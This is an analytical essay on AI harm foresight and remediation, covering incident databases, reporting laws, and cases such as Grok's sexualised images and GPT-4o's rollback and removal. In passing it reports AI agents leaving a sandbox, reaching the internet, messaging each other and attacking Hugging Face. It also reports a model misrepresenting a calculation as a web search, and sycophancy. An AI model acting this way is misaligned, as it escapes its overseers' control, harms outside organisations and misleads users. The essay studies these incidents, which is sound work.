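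The study also leaves out the risks that frontier developers test most heavily. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because those evaluations cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on virology and hacking would therefore not have counted. Testing for catastrophic misuse may well have increased while published testing for social harms declined, but the evidence for the increase comes from individual system cards, and nobody seems to have counted such tests across developers.

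The rise is clearest at level 4 (given a predicted frequency), because it started from almost nothing. But the only evidence is OpenAI's forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4. At level 5 (acted on), there are notable decisions, such as Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release, but there is no figure for the share of known risks that led to a change.

### What could change the share without better foresight

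If someone measured the share of harms foreseen in 2024 and again in 2026 and found that it had risen, the rise could have several causes besides better foresight. The most misleading is that developers add past harms to their lists of anticipated risks.

A hypothetical developer never foresees any harm. Five new kinds of harm appear each year, and each kind causes ten incidents a year from then on. At the end of each year, the developer adds that year's new kinds to its list.

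| Year | Incidents of kinds already on the list | Incidents of new kinds | Share "foreseen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 80% |

The share of recorded harms that were anticipated rises from 0% to 80%, even though the developer anticipated none of the new kinds of harm. Counting only the first occurrence of each kind would give the correct share, 0% in every year.

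New capabilities lower the share of harms that are anticipated. Suppose a developer names 80% of the harms that chatbots cause but only 40% of those that agents cause, because it has less experience with agents. If agents account for a tenth of all harms, the overall share is 76%. If they later account for half, it falls to 60%, even if the developer is as good at anticipating each kind of harm as before. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when agents broke into outside organisations in ways that earlier system cards had described poorly or not at all.

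User growth distorts the share of incidents that were foreseen less than it seems to. If twice as many people use a model in the same way, foreseen and unforeseen incidents should both roughly double, so the share should stay the same. The share changes if the new users differ from the old ones, as when people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. More users will also encounter rare harms that a small group might never have encountered, and developers are less likely to have listed those.

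Changes in reporting can raise or lower the share of recorded harms that developers foresaw. Hoffmann, writing in October 2025, counted 279 incidents added to the AI Incident Database that year, out of more than 1,200 since its launch in 2020. Jiao and colleagues found that child-related incidents rose sharply from around 2020 and faster after 2022. Part of the increase is probably real, since image generators and chatbots became widely available in those years. But developers have long warned of deepfakes, so if journalists write more about them, the extra coverage alone will raise the share.

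Even a study that avoided these problems would need about 350 incidents from each period to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share anticipated, by the usual statistical standards. There may not have been that many distinct kinds of harm from frontier models, so a study that counted only the first occurrence of each kind could detect only a very large change.

### What reporting laws will add

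The incidents in these studies reached the databases mostly through the press, campaigners and the courts. Laws that require reports from companies should add cases that no journalist has heard of. California, New York and Illinois have now joined the EU and China in passing such laws.

The new reports could also identify the system involved. In 48 of her 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm, because public accounts seldom identify the software a criminal used. Without the model's name and version, researchers can't tell which system card to compare with the harm.

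At first, however, the laws will make trends harder to read. They mostly cover severe events, which are also the ones that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, of which developers had foreseen 60, and a new law adds 100 severe ones, of which they had foreseen 90. Combining the two sets would raise the foreseen share from 60% to 75%. Researchers will have to track the reports required by law as a new series, separate from the older records.

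A reporting duty on developers alone would also leave out what other people know. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where the regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In the study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. With AI, a bank may know about a fraud, or a hospital about a wrong dose, long before the developer does.

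## Whether news coverage or severity decides what gets fixed

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it kept an earlier version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months after Adam Raine's parents sued over his suicide. If his parents are right about the cause, OpenAI took much longer to deal with the more serious harm. Both cases were in the news, so news coverage alone can't explain the difference.

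A fix here means any change that makes a harm rarer or less serious, so an apology or a promise to do better doesn't count. A developer can retrain the model, filter its answers, limit who can use it, return to an earlier version (a rollback), or pause the work that causes the harm, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

### The salience argument

Salience is the amount of public attention a harm receives. The argument that salience decides what gets fixed has three premises:

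1. Developers learn about harms mainly through publicity.
2. They can't fix everything, so they have to choose.
3. The harms that get the most publicity are often not the most severe.

If all three premises are true, many severe harms will go unfixed, but the premises don't specify how a developer chooses among the harms it knows about. Suppose a model causes 40 kinds of harm, ten of them severe. The company hears only of the 12 that the press covers, four of them severe, and has time to fix six. If it ranks the 12 by severity, it will fix all four severe harms it knows about and miss the other six severe ones. If it ranks them by coverage, it may fix only one or two severe harms. Better monitoring would help a company that ranks by severity, but a company that ranks by coverage would also have to change its priorities.

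Companies often learn about a model's behaviour from their own monitoring rather than from publicity. OpenAI found medical spam and racist role-play by watching how people used GPT-3, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour by monitoring its own staff's use. Companies depend more on publicity to learn about harm that happens after a conversation ends, which they usually hear about from a relative, a lawyer or a reporter.

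Publicity about an incident at one company can also lead another to check for similar incidents. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By then, about three months had passed since Claude first broke into a real organisation.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but a company partly decides its own capacity. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that the safety team for Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, which would mean roughly 28 to 42 million users for each team member. A team that small can fix very few problems, but the company could have hired more people.

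Developers with limited capacity sometimes use their own data, rather than publicity, to decide what to fix first. Anthropic, for example, used its counts of sycophantic conversations when it decided to start with Claude's relationship advice.

### Which harms make the news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists four stages a harm has to pass before the public hears of it: someone detects the harm, someone recognises that AI caused it, a record survives, and the record reaches a person who reports it. Small disadvantages at each stage compound. If an obvious harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage, it has a 66% chance of becoming public. An equally severe but subtler harm with a 50% chance at each stage has a 6% chance.

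The framework describes a harm that would probably stay hidden, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No individual can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is much more likely to become public. Jiao and colleagues think their collection of incidents involving children undercounts slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, for similar reasons. Every case in that collection comes through an adult, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none includes the child's own account.

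In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured which AI risks the news covers. They collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to list the negative effects each article mentioned. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries, each of which could mention several kinds of risk.

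| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images and violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The table can't show whether the press covers the worst harms most, because Allaham and colleagues counted the risks that articles discussed, including predicted ones, and didn't rate their severity. They also left out six other categories because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognising them, so the results provide little information about ordinary malfunctions.

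Environmental risks appeared in 2.4% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 0.7% of those from right-leaning ones, while existential risks appeared in 6.8% and 9.1% respectively. A risk is equally severe whichever outlet reports it, so something other than severity must explain part of the difference in coverage.

Publicity and severity are still related. Some of the most heavily covered AI harms, such as deaths and sexual images of children, are also among the worst. The third premise is most convincing for harms that develop slowly, are spread thinly over many people, or affect people journalists seldom meet.

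### What recorded responses can show

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at what happened after incidents became public. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the organisation responsible. There were 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents in the database.

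The editors had set out to collect official responses that developers or deployers had volunteered, but only five of the tagged reports were of this kind. Most of the others described what victims, parents and lawmakers did, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist's question. Even the five official responses expressed an intention to improve without explaining what the organisation had learned or would do differently. The study therefore provides much more evidence about public reactions than about fixes.

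Publicly controversial incidents drew the most responses. Three stood out: fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, articles that *Sports Illustrated* allegedly published under invented authors' names, and historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini. The New Jersey case had 21 tagged responses, although the police never recovered any of the images. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. By contrast, Richards and colleagues found little debate about harms from government agencies' use of AI, even when these included wrongful arrests.

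Other differences don't fit the idea that companies respond most when they are easiest to blame. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents where nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Most of these were deepfakes, and people seem to have demanded new laws because they had no one to hold responsible.

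The 48 incidents with responses had 638 reports between them, or about 13 each, while the other 914 averaged 4.5. This difference doesn't establish that coverage makes companies respond, because the editors learn of responses mainly from the press. If a company quietly retrains a model and no journalist notices, the database will probably show no response.

The tagging would produce this pattern even if publicity had no effect on companies. About 3.4% of all reports carry a response tag. If editors had assigned those tags at random, an incident with one report would have a 3.4% chance of having a response tag, an incident with 20 reports would have a 50% chance, and the incident with the most reports, 58, would have an 87% chance.

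The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of news coverage either. One person may submit most of the articles about an incident, and a prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about stopping the search when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The researchers therefore didn't treat the number of reports as a key factor. Their comparisons of similar incidents suggest explanations worth testing, but can't show how much publicity affects what gets fixed.

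### The sexualised images made with Grok

The images made with Grok around January 2026 are the best-documented recent example of a harm that was severe, heavily covered and partly fixed. Users posted photos of real people on X and asked Grok to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok published the results as replies. Most targets were women and girls. Some users asked for sexual poses or for blood and bruises.

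X had plenty of warning about sexual AI-generated images. In January 2024, such images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the platform, and one post got more than 47 million views. Microsoft then changed its image generator, Designer, to prevent similar abuse. In May 2025, people began reporting that users were using Grok to undress women in photographs.

EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it judged its controls sufficient. X had named the broad risk but hadn't considered its own chatbot as a source, so its foresight was at level 1 (named) at best. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because the chatbot is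 either part of X or a related system. The European Commission is still investigating.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First known cases |
| Shortly before Christmas 2025 | Grok gets an "edit image" button that works on any picture on X |
| January 2, 2026 | Coverage grows quickly; French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| January 5 | The UK regulator Ofcom asks X to explain by January 9 how it is protecting users |
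| January 9 | Grok's account on X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| January 10–16 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; xAI, Grok's developer, says X users can no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing |
| January 21 – February 1 | The three countries restore access |
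| March 19 | Grok's website and app limit image generation to paying subscribers |
| December 2 | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on an AFP story, gives the date of the edit button. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that in early January the Commission also ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

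Researchers could measure the problem because Grok posted its images publicly. The non-profit AI Forensics studied images from December 25 to January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Another AI model estimated the ages, and the "18 or younger" group would include some adults. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. On January 14, Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok.

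The restrictions were incomplete. When Grok's account stopped making images for people who didn't pay, anyone could still make them with X's edit button or the separate Grok website and app. After the announcement on January 14, some users could still make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. People were still making such images in June.

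Either news coverage or severity could explain the timing of the first major restriction. It came more than seven months after the first known cases and a week after coverage took off, which suggests that coverage prompted it. But the edit button had made the abuse much easier shortly before Christmas, so the number of victims was probably rising as quickly as the number of articles. A company that cared only about severity would also have had much stronger reasons to act in January than in May.

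On January 9, X limited the public replies that journalists were counting but left the Grok website and app open to everyone, although reporters had found far more graphic material there. If severity had decided the order, X would probably have restricted the website and app first, or at the same time.

### How long fixes took

The next table compares seven cases. The times are approximate because companies rarely publish the date on which they first learned of a problem.

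| Case | Publicity before the fix | Severity | Fix | Time from discovery to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers about suicide in Claude Fable 5 | None | Could contribute to deaths | New system prompt | Fixed before release |
| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox and posts on GitHub | None | Little actual damage | Suspended the model, then added monitoring | Unpublished, but before the public knew |
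| OpenAI agents reach the internet and message each other | None until July 2026 | Led to the Hugging Face attack | Paused some training after the attack | More than 48 days |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | High | Encouraged impulsive decisions; total harm unknown | Rollback | About 2 days |
| Deaths allegedly linked to GPT-4o | High from August 2025 | Deaths, cause disputed | Removed the model from ChatGPT | About 180 days after the Raine lawsuit |
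| Sexualised images made with Grok | Low, then very high | Thousands of victims, including children | Limited access and edits | At least 220 days from the first known cases; 7–12 from January 2 |
| Wrongful arrests using facial recognition in Detroit | Little debate, according to Richards and colleagues | People arrested for crimes they hadn't committed | Stricter police rules | After three arrests and a lawsuit |

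Developers can fix problems without publicity, at least when they find the problems themselves. Anthropic changed Fable 5 to fix a potentially severe harm that had received no press attention, and OpenAI suspended its long-running agent before the public knew about the escape.

Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick fix either. The lawsuits over GPT-4o received wide coverage, but the model stayed in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI may have had other reasons for removing it when it did, so the 180 days may not measure how quickly the company responded to the deaths.

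Severe problems can also last a long time when outsiders don't know about them. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet around May 26, and the agents were still attacking Hugging Face in July. OpenAI employees reportedly kept finding dangerous answers about poisons and biological weapons for months before a newspaper investigation in July 2026. Earlier coverage might have brought stronger action, but it might also have shown more people what they could ask for.

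These seven cases aren't a random sample, and they probably overstate how often developers fix problems that got no news coverage. Those fixes are known only because the companies chose to describe them, and a company has little reason to disclose a severe problem that it found and didn't fix.

### Other explanations for what gets fixed

**Legal liability** would explain the timing of the Grok restrictions well. X imposed its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and xAI announced the next one on the day California opened its investigation. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. UK law also requires platforms to update their risk assessments before making significant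 changes, so X could be liable for failing to assess the edit button even if it later restricted the button.

Liability and publicity are hard to separate here because Ofcom acted in response to press reports. But Ofcom's October 2026 update describes a fix that doesn't seem to have started with the press. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X, and X closed the gap after Ofcom raised it. The update also shows that a regulator can sometimes get results without clear legal powers. UK online safety law didn't let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, but the developer restricted that service after talking to Ofcom. The developer may still have feared privacy claims, lawsuits in other countries or a change in the law.

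Richards and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older incidents. Large technology companies engaged with harms to users that a regulator had authority over, and responded to other harms superficially or not at all. They also noticed that Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Organisations can usually afford better lawyers than individual users, which may explain the difference, but two incidents are far too few to show a rule.

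The law can also change which risks a company commits to managing. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a paper developed from a draft by an AI model, traces persuasion through OpenAI's safety documents. In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April 2025, the company limited its framework to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and dropped persuasion. In May 2026, it published a new framework in response to laws in California and the EU, and restored the risk as "harmful manipulation". The paper reports little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown between the two versions.

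OpenAI's use of severity to drop persuasion also shows how much the choice of risks depends on how severity is defined. The Grok images, the deaths in the lawsuits and the Hugging Face attack would all fall below OpenAI's 2025 threshold for severe harm. With a threshold that high, a company can sincerely put the most severe risks first and still leave out almost every harm that has happened.

The difficulty of the fix probably explains much of the difference between the two GPT-4o cases. OpenAI still had the previous version of the model, so it could undo the flattering update in about a day. Removing GPT-4o meant taking away a product that some people relied on. Limiting Grok's images to subscribers was also easy and may even have brought in money, whereas reliably recognising whether a person in a photo had consented would be much harder. Publicity may decide when companies act, but they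 may then choose the easiest change that will quieten the criticism.

Ease of detection can make publicity look more important than it is, because a harm that is easy to see will attract both journalists and the company's own staff. Anyone could search for Grok's public replies, but nobody outside the company could see most of what people made in the app. Easily detected harms don't always get fixed, however. OpenAI knew how to count calculator hacking, in which a model does a sum but presents it as a web search, yet it was more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. The problem was minor, and OpenAI may have had better uses for its engineers' time.

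A severe and obvious problem can go unfixed if nobody is responsible for it. X's risk reports covered the social network but not the chatbot Grok. When images made with Grok spread, X said it would punish people who used it to make illegal content, which put the responsibility on users. Incidents in which another business had deployed a large developer's language model formed a recognisable group in the database, but Richards and colleagues found no responses to them from those developers. At OpenAI, the leaders who could have stopped the tests before the Hugging Face attack either didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't understand its significance.

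These explanations can all be true of the same case. In January 2026, the Grok images were severely harmful, widely known, easy to find, legally risky and easy to restrict in part, so we can't tell from them which condition mattered most.

### Data that could settle the question

To separate the effect of publicity from that of severity, researchers need a list of harms that includes unreported ones. Companies would have to supply it from their internal records, perhaps to an auditor or regulator who keeps the details confidential. For each harm, the list would need to show when the company first knew, how it found out, when it made each change, and whether the harm became rarer afterwards. It would also need rough estimates of the cost of a fix and the company's legal exposure, since both could affect the timing. People who hadn't seen the news coverage could then rate each harm's severity.

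With such records, researchers could compare equally severe harms that received different amounts of coverage. If severity decides what gets fixed, a company would fix severe harms quickly with or without coverage, whereas if publicity decides, it would fix even minor harms quickly when journalists write about them. Researchers would also have to compare the dates of the coverage and the fix, because a fix often produces its own news stories, and coverage that appeared after a company had begun the fix can't have caused it.

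Even then, journalists might have covered some harms more because they were worse in ways the ratings didn't capture. Researchers could address this by looking for coverage that varied by chance. For example, two similar problems might become public a week apart, one on a quiet day and the other on the day of a national election. If companies consistently took longer to fix the problems that an unrelated event had pushed out of the news, that would be good evidence that publicity affects how quickly problems get fixed.

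Medicines and cars would be a useful comparison because regulators collect reports of side effects and defects from doctors, patients and drivers, whether or not the press covers them. Researchers could check whether heavily covered drugs get safety warnings sooner than less-covered drugs with a similar rate of injury, and do the same for car recalls. The results would apply only partly to AI, because a carmaker may need months to repair every vehicle, while a developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it for everyone in a day.
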